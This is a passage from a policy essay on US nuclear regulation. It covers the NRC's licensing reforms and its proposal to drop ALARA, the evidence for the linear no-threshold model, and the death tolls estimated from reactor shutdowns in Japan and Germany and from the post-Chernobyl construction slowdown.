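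Holding the hearing and the technical review at the same time should save months without reducing scrutiny, and the rule leaves the safety standards unchanged. A fixed deadline for the whole review is riskier. In Cohen's data, the longest delays came when regulators couldn't yet answer questions people had raised about accidents, so a deadline would matter most for the designs that regulators understand least. Regulators could reject an application when they run out of time, but an agency ordered to speed up has a strong reason not to.

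The Energy Department has meanwhile set up a faster route for test reactors, which it authorises itself. It chose 11 projects in August 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026). The president wanted three of them to reach *criticality*, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced that Deployable Energy's Unity reactor was the third to do so, just before the deadline. A fourth, from Aalo Atomics, followed within days, and Oklo announced another in August.

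That is very fast, but the speed isn't much evidence about safety. Acharya and Tamborrino (2026), in *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors*, note that the administration had set the goal for itself. *Department of Energy Celebrates Fourth Criticality Ahead of July 4th Goal* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026) reports that the fourth reactor ran at zero power, which means it produced almost no heat. A test like that can confirm that the fuel behaves as the designers calculated, but it can't show whether the cooling system works in an emergency, how the materials age or how well a crew copes with a fault. The NRC still has to judge those things before a commercial version can open. Under the October rule, a company that relies on the department's data must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.

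### Independence and the courts

Putting the Energy Department in charge of approving reactors partly restores an arrangement that Congress abandoned in the 1970s. The AEC had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. During the hearings on emergency core cooling, opponents accused it of hiding its engineers' doubts and intimidating staff who disagreed. According to Benson, the damage to the AEC's reputation helped lead Congress to abolish it and give regulation to the NRC. Andersen (2026), in *Nuclear Power's Role in Meeting Energy Demand While Combating Global Warming*, notes that the programmes for promoting nuclear energy now belong to the Energy Department.

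In November 2026, the NRC also narrowed the role of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the independent experts who doubted Fermi 1 in 1956. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee will concentrate on new kinds of reactor and the most important safety questions. The committee would presumably still review a design as unusual as Fermi 1, but it might not review one that looks familiar and has a serious flaw nobody has noticed.

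People disagree about how much the NRC's independence matters. *Nuclear power's new rule book* (Joslin, Rowell and colleagues, 2026), written by a group of engineers and lawyers, rejects the view that a less independent NRC would inevitably lead to accidents. It notes that the Environmental Protection Agency has saved many lives while answering directly to the president. But it also rejects the argument that new reactors will be safe because the old ones have been, since the old record came from well-understood reactors under the old rules, and both the reactors and the rules are changing. Andersen, who wants more nuclear power, likewise gives strict licensing and mandatory design features much of the credit for that record.

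The reforms may also be vulnerable in court. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 requires the NRC to regulate in an "efficient" way. The agency first responded that the word meant the same as it did in the principles the agency adopted in 1991. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* in June 2024 that judges need not accept a federal agency's reading of an unclear law. Joslin and colleagues expect courts to take "efficient" to mean that benefits must justify costs, and expect that the NRC will have to show this for each new rule and licensing decision.

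That would extend the logic of the backfit test to all of licensing, which is close to what critics of regulation want. It could threaten some long-standing safety practices, because the NRC deliberately requires backup systems and extra margins whose added benefit may not justify their cost. It could also slow licensing, because a cost-benefit analysis requires an estimate of how likely an accident is, and engineers have little operating experience with advanced reactors on which to base one. Assuming the worst case instead would often make a reactor look too dangerous to approve.

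Joslin and colleagues warn that if the NRC skips this analysis to meet its deadlines, members of the public, small nuclear companies or rival energy industries could challenge its decisions. If the NRC lost, the delay might exceed the time saved by faster reviews. After the Calvert Cliffs ruling, licensing halted for at least 18 months, which is as long as the executive order now allows for an entire review.

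## What low-dose radiation studies say about the rules built on them

When the NRC values every avoided person-rem at $5,200, it assumes that tiny doses to many people do as much harm as a larger dose to one person, if the totals are equal. This assumption follows from the *linear no-threshold model* (LNT), under which cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and no dose is entirely safe. If the model overstates the danger of small doses, rules that reduce them save fewer lives than regulators think, and perhaps none.

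Most studies measure dose in sieverts. One sievert is 100 rem, and by a common estimate it gives a person about a 5 per cent chance of dying from a cancer caused by the radiation. Under LNT, a hundredth of that dose carries a hundredth of that risk.

### How ALARA works beneath the limits

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) limits a radiation worker to 5 rem a year and a member of the public to 0.1 rem a year from a licensed site. A fixed limit is enough to prevent skin burns, which happen only above a known dose. But if the linear no-threshold model (LNT) is right, some risk of cancer remains at every dose below the limit, so the NRC also requires companies to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). A plant might add shielding, or rehearse a repair so that workers spend less time near the source.

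Critics such as the engineer Jack Devanney, in *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop*, argue that this duty has no natural stopping point. If nuclear electricity became much cheaper than coal power, plants could afford more protection, so regulators could call more protection reasonable. Safety spending would rise until nuclear power had lost its price advantage.

The NRC's benchmark for "reasonable" spending is based on the cost of each person-rem avoided, not on what a plant can afford. Suppose one shield costs $40,000 and avoids 10 person-rem, or $4,000 each, while a second costs the same but avoids only 2, or $20,000 each. With a benchmark of $5,200 per person-rem, the plant should buy only the first, whatever it earns from electricity. The benchmark hasn't risen much after inflation. In 1975 the NRC used $1,000 per person-rem to judge equipment that reduces radioactive releases, which is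 about $4,400 in 2014 dollars, compared with $5,200 in the same dollars for the newer benchmark.

However, plants often spend more than the benchmark. The NRC reports that the amounts companies will pay to avoid a person-rem vary widely and are generally well above $5,200. It blames the vagueness of "reasonable" combined with the threat of enforcement, since a company may have to explain itself to an inspector if it does too little but only loses money if it does too much. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the American Nuclear Society, a professional body, as also saying that companies often minimise dose when they are supposed to weigh costs against benefits.

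The critics are right that ALARA often lacks a stopping point in practice. But the evidence points to cautious companies and unclear enforcement, and doesn't show regulators raising their demands whenever nuclear power gets cheaper. Companies would also do some of this work without the rule, because restricted access and extra surveys make jobs in high-radiation areas slower and more expensive.

Reducing dose can also increase other dangers. In *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (McDermott, 2026), Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements (NCRP), gives the example of a worker who wears full protective clothing and a respirator to avoid a little airborne radioactivity. In her view, the heat stress could do the worker more harm than the radiation. A sensible reading of ALARA would take into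 account the heat, which a worker or manager who thinks only about the dose record would ignore.

### What LNT predicts for Three Mile Island

The NRC estimates that the roughly two million people around Three Mile Island received an average of about 1 millirem from the 1979 accident, or 0.00001 sieverts. Under LNT, the expected number of deaths is the population multiplied by the average dose and the risk per sievert:

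2,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.05 = 1

Soon after the accident, a group of federal experts that included NRC staff estimated a somewhat higher total dose of 3,300 person-rem, which gives 1.65 deaths. LNT therefore predicts one or two cancer deaths among two million people over their remaining lifetimes.

No study of the area could confirm or refute this. About 20 per cent of Americans die of solid cancers (all cancers except those of the blood), so a population of this size would have about 400,000 such deaths without any accident. Even if researchers knew the underlying risk exactly, chance alone would typically move the total up or down by about 570, so they could not detect one extra death.

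The number of people a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the dose, so studying a tenth of the dose requires a hundred times as many people. The table shows how many people a study would need for the predicted extra deaths to reach the usual standard of statistical significance.

| Average dose | People needed |
|---|---|
| 10 rem | 25,000 |
| 1 rem | 2.5 million |
| 0.1 rem (the yearly public limit) | 250 million |
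| 0.001 rem (Three Mile Island) | 2.5 trillion |

These are best cases, because in a real study the exposed group may smoke more or eat differently than the comparison group. Even a small difference of that kind can hide the effect of radiation or create a false one.

An effect that nobody can detect may still be large. If 50 million people each received 0.1 rem, LNT would predict 2,500 deaths. Chance variation in a population that size is about 2,800, so those deaths wouldn't stand out. But this calculation can't show that the deaths are real, because it assumes LNT holds at the doses where the evidence is weakest. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations most countries follow, advises against predicting deaths by adding up trivial doses across large populations. The calculation still gives a sense of scale for Three Mile Island. If LNT understated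 the risk tenfold, the estimate would be 10 to 20 deaths, and if there is a safe dose, it would be zero.

### What the main studies found

The most influential evidence comes from survivors of the atomic bombs in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In *Studies of the Mortality of Atomic Bomb Survivors, Report 14*, Ozasa and colleagues (2012) followed about 86,600 people from 1950 to 2003, using doses estimated from each person's location and shielding. They attributed about 530 of the 10,929 deaths from solid cancer to radiation. For someone exposed at 30, the risk of dying of solid cancer at 70 rose by 42 per cent per gray. (A gray measures absorbed energy and equals one sievert for gamma rays, the most important radiation here.) The risk rose roughly in a straight line with dose, and the best estimate of a threshold was zero. But the increase was statistically significant only when the researchers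 included doses up to about 0.2 gray, or 20 rem, 200 times the yearly public limit.

The survivors also received their doses almost instantly, while a nuclear worker's dose builds up over a career. Cells may repair damage better when it accumulates slowly. Experts therefore often reduce the estimated risk at low doses and low dose rates, commonly by half. The 5 per cent figure already includes such a reduction.

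Studies of nuclear workers test whether slow exposure is safer. *Cancer Mortality after Low Dose Exposure to Ionising Radiation in Workers in France, the United Kingdom, and the United States* (Richardson and colleagues, 2023) reports results from INWORKS, the largest international study of this kind. The study linked the dose records of 309,932 workers to causes of death, and 28,089 of the workers had died of solid cancer. The death rate from solid cancer rose by 52 per cent per gray, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 27 to 77 per cent. At that rate, a career dose of 2 rem would raise a worker's risk of dying from solid cancer by about 1 per cent, from a baseline of 20 per cent, for example, to about 20.2 per cent.

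Excluding workers with more than 10 rem roughly doubled the estimated risk per unit of dose, although it also made the estimate much less certain. If a threshold protected people from small doses, the estimate should have fallen. Multiplying the 52 per cent increase by a baseline of 20 per cent gives, very roughly, a 10 per cent risk of death per sievert. That is twice the usual figure of 5 per cent, which is close to the lower end of the confidence interval. INWORKS therefore gives little support to the idea that slow exposure is much safer.

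The study's main weakness is its lack of individual smoking records. If workers with higher doses also smoked more, smoking could explain part of the result. When the researchers excluded deaths from lung cancer, the estimate changed only modestly. Smoking is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase, though other differences between workers with high and low doses could still have contributed.

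The Million Person Study, an American project covering about a million workers and veterans, gives a more mixed picture. One part of it, *Mortality from Leukemia, Cancer and Heart Disease among U.S. Nuclear Power Plant Workers, 1957–2011* (Boice et al., 2022), followed about 135,000 people. Workers with higher doses died more often from most types of leukaemia, but the study found little evidence that solid cancers rose with dose. The solid cancer result is a reason not to treat INWORKS as settling the matter. It doesn't establish a safe dose, because leukaemia did increase and a study of this size could miss a small increase in solid cancers.

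In its 2018 *Commentary No. 27*, the NCRP reviewed 29 studies and judged that 20 supported the linear no-threshold model at least weakly, five did not and four were inconclusive. It concluded that no other model was more practical or prudent for radiation protection. This is a judgement about what regulators should assume, and one can accept it while doubting that risk is exactly proportional to dose all the way down to zero.

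### The dispute over a safe dose

Opponents of LNT point out that cells repair damaged DNA and that small doses can trigger protective responses. They also cite places with high natural radiation, such as Kerala in southern India, where the sand contains radioactive thorium. Nair and colleagues (2009) followed about 70,000 residents there and found no rise in cancer with dose. Their best estimate of the change in cancer risk per gray was slightly below zero, but the margin of error included the 42 per cent increase found in the bomb survivors. The result is therefore compatible both with slow exposure being harmless and with LNT.

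Some opponents go further and argue that small doses improve health. In 2015, petitioners asked the NRC to drop ALARA, double the worker limit to 10 rem and give the public the same limit. The agency refused in 2021, noting that no authoritative scientific body supported using this theory to set rules.

Defenders of LNT reply that a single particle or ray can damage DNA in a way that leads to cancer, so a threshold could exist only if repair worked perfectly below it. The NRC also cites a 2020 analysis of low-dose studies, which concluded that a threshold, if there is one, is no higher than about 1 rem. If so, the yearly limit of 5 rem for workers can't be a proven safe level. The finding matters less for the public, because the NRC restricts some radioactive releases to 10 millirem a year, a hundredth of that possible threshold, and studies are far from being able to show whether such doses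 do harm.

The May 2025 executive order objected that the rules require nuclear plants to protect people from radiation below natural levels. Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), written by former Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) staff, draws the opposite conclusion from background radiation. The average American already receives about 620 millirem a year from nature, medicine and other sources, so a plant's radiation always adds to an existing dose. Even if there is a threshold below which radiation does no harm, it helps only if the total dose stays below it. This is a good answer to anyone who treats a plant's 10 millirem as if people received no other radiation. It is less convincing if cells can fully repair the damage from background radiation and still have capacity to repair more, which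 nobody has shown or ruled out.

### The proposal to drop ALARA

In July 2026 the NRC proposed removing ALARA from its rules while keeping the linear no-threshold (LNT) model. The executive order had directed it to reconsider both on the grounds that they lacked a sound scientific basis. The NRC concluded that no alternative to LNT had enough scientific support for regulators to use. It also considered relying only on fixed dose limits, with no further precautions required below them, but decided that the evidence didn't support this.

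The replacement is a *graded approach*, in which set doses trigger set precautions. Companies would still have to train workers who may receive more than 100 millirem a year and monitor those who may receive more than 500, but their open-ended duty to reduce doses further would change. Under planned guidance, a company could turn down any measure that costs more than $5,200 per person-rem avoided, as long as doses stay within the limits. It wouldn't have to analyse public doses below 25 millirem a year.

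The NRC says this would restore ALARA's original meaning. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters, "We're just removing the ambiguity." Katy Huff, a former assistant secretary for nuclear energy, told McDermott she had expected the agency to define "reasonable" instead, although she is open to the new approach. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists wants the NRC to keep ALARA and improve it. The NRC answers that a clarification wouldn't last because the habit of reducing every dose has become too strong. The Environmental Protection Network thinks guidance with explicit stopping points could solve the problem, and that the NRC should have to show why such guidance couldn't.

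Nieh also says the dose limits are not changing, which is true of the standard limits but leaves out new exceptions. A company could let a worker receive up to 10 rem in one year, twice the usual limit, if the worker's five-year total stayed within 25 rem. Existing rules allow something similar in exceptional circumstances, but require so much paperwork that no company has used the option since the NRC created it in 1991. Companies could also ask, case by case, for a public limit above 100 millirem, and the current ceiling of 500 millirem on such requests would disappear.

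Higley objects that the worker limit is too high to use without ALARA. The ICRP recommends an average of 2 rem a year, well below the American limit of 5 rem. The NRC earlier decided not to match it, partly because workers' doses were already lower. ALARA helped keep those doses low, so removing it weakens that reason for keeping the limit at 5 rem. The NRC expects doses to stay far below the limits anyway, because companies have their own reasons to avoid radiation.

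The proposal would also raise the standard for some radioactive releases from 10 to 25 millirem a year. The NRC calculates that a person who received the full amount for 70 years would have about a 9-in-10,000 chance of a fatal cancer from it, up from 3.5 in 10,000 under the current standard. The agency considers both risks small compared with the 20 per cent of people who die of cancer anyway. Almost nobody would receive that much, because the standard is based on a hypothetical person living at the edge of the site. The EPA studied releases from 412 facilities and found that most caused doses of less than 1 millirem a year.

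The NRC's present standard seems to allow a higher cancer risk than the EPA does for toxic air pollutants, although Nordhaus complained that the NRC holds reactors to tighter limits. The EPA has generally treated a lifetime risk of about 1 in 10,000 to the most exposed person as the upper end of what is acceptable, compared with the NRC's 3.5 in 10,000. The Environmental Protection Network accuses the NRC of making radiation "a privileged pollutant".

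The Energy Department had already dropped ALARA in 2025, without asking for public comment, according to Zhang. Its rules cover its own reactors and those in its pilot programme, so the companies racing to start test reactors in the summer of 2026 didn't have to follow ALARA. The NRC's rules apply much more widely, to commercial reactors, hospitals and other users of radioactive material.

The NRC's change was still a proposal when public comments closed on 31 August 2026. In July the agency said it expected to finish within months, and it must respond to significant comments when it issues the final rule. Until a final rule takes effect, its licensees must still follow ALARA.

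### How much ALARA costs

The NRC estimates that the whole package of changes, including many unrelated to ALARA, would save industry about $9.5 million a year, or about $10.5 million with the savings to regulators included. The Environmental Protection Network calculates that industry's share comes to about $560 for each of more than 17,000 licences. American nuclear plants sell more than $40 billion of electricity a year, so even if they received all of industry's savings, the amount would be less than 0.03 per cent of their sales.

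That estimate is probably lower than ALARA's full cost, because it covers only savings the NRC could quantify and existing plants may keep their current practices. It is also a poor guide to reactors not yet designed, which might need less shielding under the new rule. But ALARA would have to cost far more than this to explain much of the price of nuclear power. In a hypothetical case, a large reactor avoids 100 person-rem a year at $20,000 each, almost four times the NRC's benchmark. Its spending above the benchmark would be about $1.5 million a year, or 0.4 per cent of $400 million in annual sales.

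American costs rose most in construction, where ALARA applies only indirectly. Builders have to plan shielding and leave room for maintenance, but a plant contains no nuclear fuel for most of its construction. The emergency cooling systems and the extra paperwork for steel and concrete came mainly from efforts to prevent accidents. LNT may matter more through those accident rules than through ALARA, because an accident could spread small doses over millions of people, and most of the predicted deaths far from the plant would then be calculated using LNT. If small doses are harmless, preventing an accident is worth less than regulators assume, although evacuation and lost land would still do damage.

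The NRC hasn't estimated how much exposure would increase without ALARA. Its draft analysis lists higher exposure for workers and the public under "Benefits", with health effects of "unknown magnitude" that it expects to be minimal. The Environmental Protection Network argues that because the NRC accepts LNT, it can't treat extra radiation as a benefit and should calculate the harm.

The NRC has counted $10.5 million a year in savings from dropping ALARA. It values each person-rem of dose avoided at $5,200, so, ignoring inflation, those savings wouldn't justify the change if it raised the total dose to workers and the public by more than about 2,000 person-rem a year. That is roughly the total dose from Three Mile Island, by the NRC's estimate, and corresponds to slightly more than one predicted death a year.

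The NRC makes a stronger argument when it suggests that ALARA, by discouraging nuclear power, may do society more harm than the radiation itself would, though it hasn't counted the savings from avoiding that harm. If dropping the rule let one large reactor open a year earlier, and that reactor replaced a power source that killed 50 people a year, the lives saved would outnumber the deaths predicted over about 40 years at the break-even point. Nieh expects little change at existing plants but thinks companies designing smaller reactors could move faster. The Environmental Protection Network replies that the NRC has given no evidence for this, and asks it to identify delays caused by ALARA.

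## What happened when reactors were closed or never built

Whether a rule that holds back nuclear power causes deaths depends on what people do without the reactor. Comparing places with and without reactors can't answer this, because they also differ in wealth, weather and industry. Ideally, researchers would switch off reactors at random and count the deaths. Something close to that happened after the accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, when several countries shut working reactors or stopped building new ones for reasons that had little to do with how polluted, cold or rich the surrounding area was. Economists call such an event a *natural experiment*. If deaths then rise most in the places that lost the most nuclear power, the loss is the likely reason.

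### Colder homes in Japan

Japan had stopped all its reactors within 14 months of the Fukushima accident. Power companies burned imported fuel instead, and the fossil share of electricity rose from 62 to 88 per cent in four years. Neidell and colleagues estimate that the shutdown led to at least 1,280 deaths in 21 cities. They looked at the price of electricity, which most Japanese households use for heating, rather than at smoke.

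Each region had one power company, which needed the government's permission to raise prices. Prices therefore moved in jumps, at different times in different regions, and usually rose more where the company had relied on reactors.

| Region | Nuclear share of electricity, 2010 | Price rise, January 2011 to December 2014 | Hours below freezing per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 28% | 38% | 43 |
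| Hokkaido | 44% | 33% | 2,011 |
| Kansai | 44% | 29% | 31 |
| Chugoku | 3% | 15% | 82 |
| Okinawa | 0% | 14% | not studied |

When the price rose by 10 per cent, households cut their electricity use by about 3 per cent roughly two months later, after they had seen the bill. The researchers then compared each city with itself in colder and milder weather. Every extra hour below freezing raised the death rate by 0.028 per cent, and a 10 per cent price rise made that effect about a third larger. The extra deaths were mainly from heart and circulatory disease. In mild weather the price had no detectable effect on deaths, as one would expect if cold homes were the cause. By this estimate, higher electricity prices accounted for 320 of the 1,683 deaths that freezing weather caused in the 21 cities each year from 2011 to 2014.

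The total of 1,280 depends heavily on Sapporo, the only city in the sample from the northern island of Hokkaido. Sapporo has about 5 per cent of the sample's people but roughly 60 per cent of their hours below freezing. People there often heat with kerosene or gas, so electricity prices should matter less to them. When Neidell and colleagues left Hokkaido out, the link between prices and deaths from cold became stronger, although less certain, so it wasn't due to Sapporo alone. But if the link is weaker in Sapporo than elsewhere, the total is too high.

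The researchers also attribute the whole price rise to the shutdown. This probably overstates the shutdown's effect, because prices also rose by 14 per cent in Okinawa, which had no reactors, and oil was expensive in those years. But they probably understate the effect by counting only each year's new increase, about 5.8 per cent on average, since people in 2014 were still paying for the increases of 2012 and 2013. They also leave out anyone killed by smoke from the extra fuel.

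The 21 cities hold 28 per cent of Japan's population, and scaling up to the whole country gives over 4,500 deaths. That assumes people elsewhere have the same weather and respond to prices in the same way. This is a strong assumption because one region has more than forty times as many freezing hours as another, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

The government also ran campaigns asking people to save energy. According to Neidell and colleagues, He and Tanaka (2023) found that these campaigns also increased deaths, but in hot weather rather than cold. Neidell and colleagues found no such hot-weather effect from prices. Both results can be right, because the campaigns explain more of the fall in electricity use on hot days than prices do. However, deaths from the campaigns resulted partly from how the government handled the shortage, and a different response might have avoided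 some of them.

### Where the evacuation deaths belong

Neidell and colleagues compare their estimate with a projection that radiation from the accident will eventually kill about 130 people. By that comparison, the shutdown was roughly ten times as deadly as the accident, even counting only the 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities. But the evacuation had also killed an estimated 1,232 people by March 2015, which brings the accident's toll to 1,362, slightly more than the toll in the cities. The national estimate of 4,500 is still over three times as high. It is the fairer comparison, since the accident's toll isn't limited to those cities, but it is less certain.

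The evacuation deaths are hard to classify. They wouldn't have happened without the accident, so they count as deaths from nuclear power. But officials moved people to protect them from radiation. If the doses would have done little harm, some of these deaths also count as deaths from too much caution.

Neither comparison quite fits the decision Japan faced, because closing the other reactors could only prevent another accident, not undo the first. At 4,500 deaths in four years, the shutdown would have saved lives on balance only if it prevented an accident as deadly as Fukushima about every 14 months. Counting only the deaths in the 21 cities, the interval is a little over four years. Accidents that deadly had been far less frequent at Japan's reactors, although another accident could have been much worse.

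A short shutdown is easier to defend than a long one, because in March 2011 nobody knew whether other plants had the same weakness, and inspectors could look for it without the reactors running. But only two reactors restarted before August 2015, and those ran for about 14 months from July 2012.

### Coal in Germany

Germany's closures make a cleaner experiment, because Germany had no tsunami or accident, and the cost and condition of its reactors had not changed. Its government had recently agreed to let the newest reactors run into the 2030s. After Fukushima, an estimated 250,000 people protested, and the government took eight of the country's 17 reactors offline and then closed them permanently. It closed two more by 2017.

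A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading because coal became cheaper and renewable capacity more than doubled between 2010 and 2017. In *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) therefore used a machine-learning model to predict how much each power plant would have generated with and without the closures, based on hourly records of demand, weather, fuel prices and output. In *The Unintended Consequences*, Winters lists average yearly results that match those in an early version of the study.

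| Source | With closures (TWh) | Without closures (TWh) | Extra deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 86 | 139 | – |
| Hard coal | 118 | 90 | 905 |
| Lignite (brown coal) | 160 | 154 | 155 |
| Gas | 40 | 32 | 73 |
| Oil | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| Net exports | 17 | 27 | not counted |
| Renewables and other | 176 | 176 | – |

Coal supplied about two-thirds of the replacement electricity and caused more than 90 per cent of the extra deaths. German coal plants generated about as much in 2017 as in 2010, so people breathed about as much coal smoke as before the closures, but they would have breathed less if the reactors had stayed open. The total of about 1,140 deaths covers only German plants, so it omits deaths from any fuel that Germany's neighbours burned to replace the electricity it no longer exported.

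In the January 2020 draft, Jarvis and colleagues put the cost of Germany's nuclear phase-out at $12 billion a year, over 70 per cent of it from deaths. Critics of the phase-out still quote that draft, as in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) and the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. The published estimate is lower, €3 billion to €8 billion a year, but most of it still comes from deaths caused by air pollution.

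Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile. To save lives overall, closing the ten reactors would have had to prevent an accident killing 10,000 people about every nine years, or one killing 100,000 about every 90 years.

The main objection concerns the last row of the table, where the researchers assumed that Germany would have produced the same amount of renewable electricity with or without the phase-out. Supporters of the phase-out can argue that losing the reactors pushed the country to build more wind and solar power. If so, renewables replaced some of the lost nuclear output, and the study overstates the harm. But to cancel the harm completely, the closures would have had to prompt enough extra renewable generation to supply all 53 TWh of replacement electricity, roughly 30 per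 cent of Germany's output from renewables and other sources. An effect that large seems unlikely, because Germany was already expanding renewables to cut its carbon emissions. A smaller effect is plausible and would reduce the estimated death toll roughly in proportion.

The German case also supports the critics' complaint that people rarely count the harm of going without a technology. In Grist's *The Cost of Germany Going off Nuclear Power*, Jarvis said the debate had been about electricity prices and carbon emissions, with air pollution "a second order consideration at best". In a 2015 survey, 81 per cent of German residents supported the phase-out.

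### Later German estimates

Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, and estimates of the total harm vary widely. Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues (2025) calculate in *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* that keeping the reactors would have avoided 5,800 deaths and 230 million tonnes of greenhouse gases. Fossil fuels would have supplied about 27 per cent of German electricity in 2023 instead of 47 per cent. The pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet gave far higher figures of 19,200 deaths and 730 million tonnes in *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2025), and WePlanet (2026) has since raised them to 24,000 deaths and 950 million tonnes.

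These estimates differ by a factor of four, but both imply about 25 deaths per million tonnes of emissions. Most of the difference therefore comes from how much extra fossil fuel use each attributes to the closures. WePlanet assumes that until 2023 coal replaced 98 per cent of the missing nuclear electricity and gas the rest. Jarvis and colleagues, who modelled each plant, found a much smaller share for coal. WePlanet also notes that gas, which kills fewer people, has replaced more of the missing electricity since 2023.

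Germans also argue about the cost. A 2024 paper by Jan Emblemsvåg compared Germany's actual energy policy with one that invested in nuclear power. Researchers at the Fraunhofer institute ISI replied, in *Critical response to the scientific article*, that he had compared selected cash flows instead of the cost of two complete energy systems. They also suspected that he had overstated wind investment in 2002 about fourfold, although they hadn't checked his data in detail. The objection matters because a system built around wind and solar farms needs different grids and backup plants from one built around reactors.

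Neither dispute settles what Germany should build next. When the first German study appeared, a commentator named Delucchi told Grist that the more important question was how much nuclear energy the world should have once it stops using fossil fuels entirely. Closing a reactor in a country with no coal plants left would cost money but cause far fewer deaths.

### American closures

In a smaller American case, Severnini (2017) studied how shutting nuclear plants in the Tennessee Valley in the 1980s affected coal-fired generation and infant health. According to Neidell and colleagues, the closures led to more particle pollution. The plants closed while the NRC was imposing the rules that followed Three Mile Island, so these closures bear more directly on American safety policy than the German ones do. But the increase in pollution doesn't show whether the plants were safe enough to keep running.

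When a large American plant closed in 2012, gas plants in the same state replaced its output. Davis and Hausman (2016) found that this raised generating costs and carbon emissions. In the German figures, air pollution from each extra terawatt-hour killed about 32 people if the power came from hard coal and about nine if it came from gas. If gas had replaced all of Germany's lost nuclear power, the closures would have killed about 470 people a year instead of 1,140. If hard coal had replaced all of it, they would have killed about 1,700.

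### The reactors nobody built after Chernobyl

Critics of regulation mostly complain about reactors that never opened. These are harder to study than closed reactors because researchers can't compare outcomes before and after a shutdown. The most ambitious attempt, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024), estimates that the slowdown in reactor construction after Chernobyl has led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, including 141 million in the United States.

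They reach the total by multiplying a number of missing plants by the years of life each would have saved. In the 34 countries that have ever had reactors, the number of operating reactors grew more slowly after 1986, by 0.301 a year in the average country. Over 38 years, that makes

0.301 × 34 × 38 ≈ 389

To estimate each plant's benefit, they used satellite measurements of haze from 2001 to 2020. The air over the nearest city became clearer when a nuclear plant opened. They converted the change in haze into a change in fine-particle pollution, and then into life expectancy for people living nearby. The estimated gain was about 816,000 years of life per plant.

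Makarin and colleagues warn readers not to take the result literally. The satellite data begin 15 years after the accident, and a new plant may displace more or less fossil fuel now than it would have in the 1980s. China also raises the estimate because plants there replaced very dirty coal. Leaving China out cuts the effect on haze by about a third, and the researchers used that lower figure.

The calculation also mixes reactors with plants, which they don't mention. It multiplies 389 missing reactors by 816,000 years of life per plant, but many plants have several reactors. If the average plant had two, the total would fall by half, to about 160 million years.

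The estimate of missing reactors is weaker still, because it attributes nearly everything that slowed construction after 1986 to Chernobyl. Makarin and colleagues extend the earlier trend and attribute 173 missing American plants to the accident. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) also concludes that the disaster ended reactor construction in the United States. The number of American reactors did stop growing soon after the accident, but it would have stopped around then even without Chernobyl. American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by the late 1970s. Reactors often took more than a decade to build, so the ones opening in the mid-1980s came from the earlier boom.

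Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) also treats the accident as one of several factors in nuclear power's decline. According to *Energy Realpolitik* (2008), licensing made reactors slow and expensive to build, but a glut of cheap oil and gas did more to make them uncompetitive.

Makarin and colleagues couldn't put a value on the meltdowns avoided by not building the reactors, but a rough calculation suggests that this omission matters less than the others. If the 389 reactors had opened steadily over the period, they would have run for about 7,400 reactor-years. At the 1-in-20,000 yearly chance of core damage that the researchers give for existing American plants, a meltdown would have been unlikely but possible. The industry's record of three meltdown accidents so far suggests closer to one. Suppose the true loss from pollution were only a hundredth of the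 published figure, or about 3 million years of life. An accident would still have to kill around 300,000 people, at ten years of life each, to match it. It is uncertain how many reactors Chernobyl stopped, but if it stopped hundreds that would have replaced coal, not building them almost certainly led to more deaths than it prevented.

The July 2024 draft is still the latest available, but the paper may change. Makarin lists it as "major revision coming" in *Working Papers and Selected Work in Progress*.

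### Coal and oil interests

The draft reports that construction slowed much more sharply in democracies, which had 294 of the world's 363 reactors in 1985. Qian's 2023 summary, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, adds that the slowdown came from longer construction delays and was greater in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves. The researchers suspected that coal, oil and gas interests had used the public's fear to hold back a competitor.

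For the United States, Makarin and colleagues compared campaign donations from 381 fossil-fuel companies with votes in Congress on nuclear bills. After Chernobyl, but not before, members who received more of this money voted against nuclear power more often, mainly when the vote was close. In the decade after the accident, the companies' donations rose by nearly half relative to those of other firms, although the margin of error is wide. Newspapers that had carried more fossil-fuel advertising before the accident published more articles against nuclear power after it.

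The British evidence is easier to interpret, because mining unions openly sponsored some Labour members of Parliament. After Chernobyl, those members each gave about one more anti-nuclear speech every eight months than other members. The average member gave one every four years. The sponsored members didn't start talking more about hospitals, health or clean water, so a general concern for safety probably wasn't the reason. They had another obvious motive, because the government saw nuclear power as a way to depend less on the miners, who had lost a long strike the year before the accident.

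None of this shows how many reactors the lobbying stopped. Companies may have given money to politicians who already opposed nuclear power, and a speech in Parliament does not by itself close a reactor. Still, if the researchers are right, some of the blame belongs to industries that gained from fewer reactors, rather than to cautious regulators. That is closer to Watkins's view, that companies profit from scarcity, than to Nordhaus's. The two views are compatible, since a company can try to hold back a rival by lobbying for stricter rules on it.

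### Older reactors kept running

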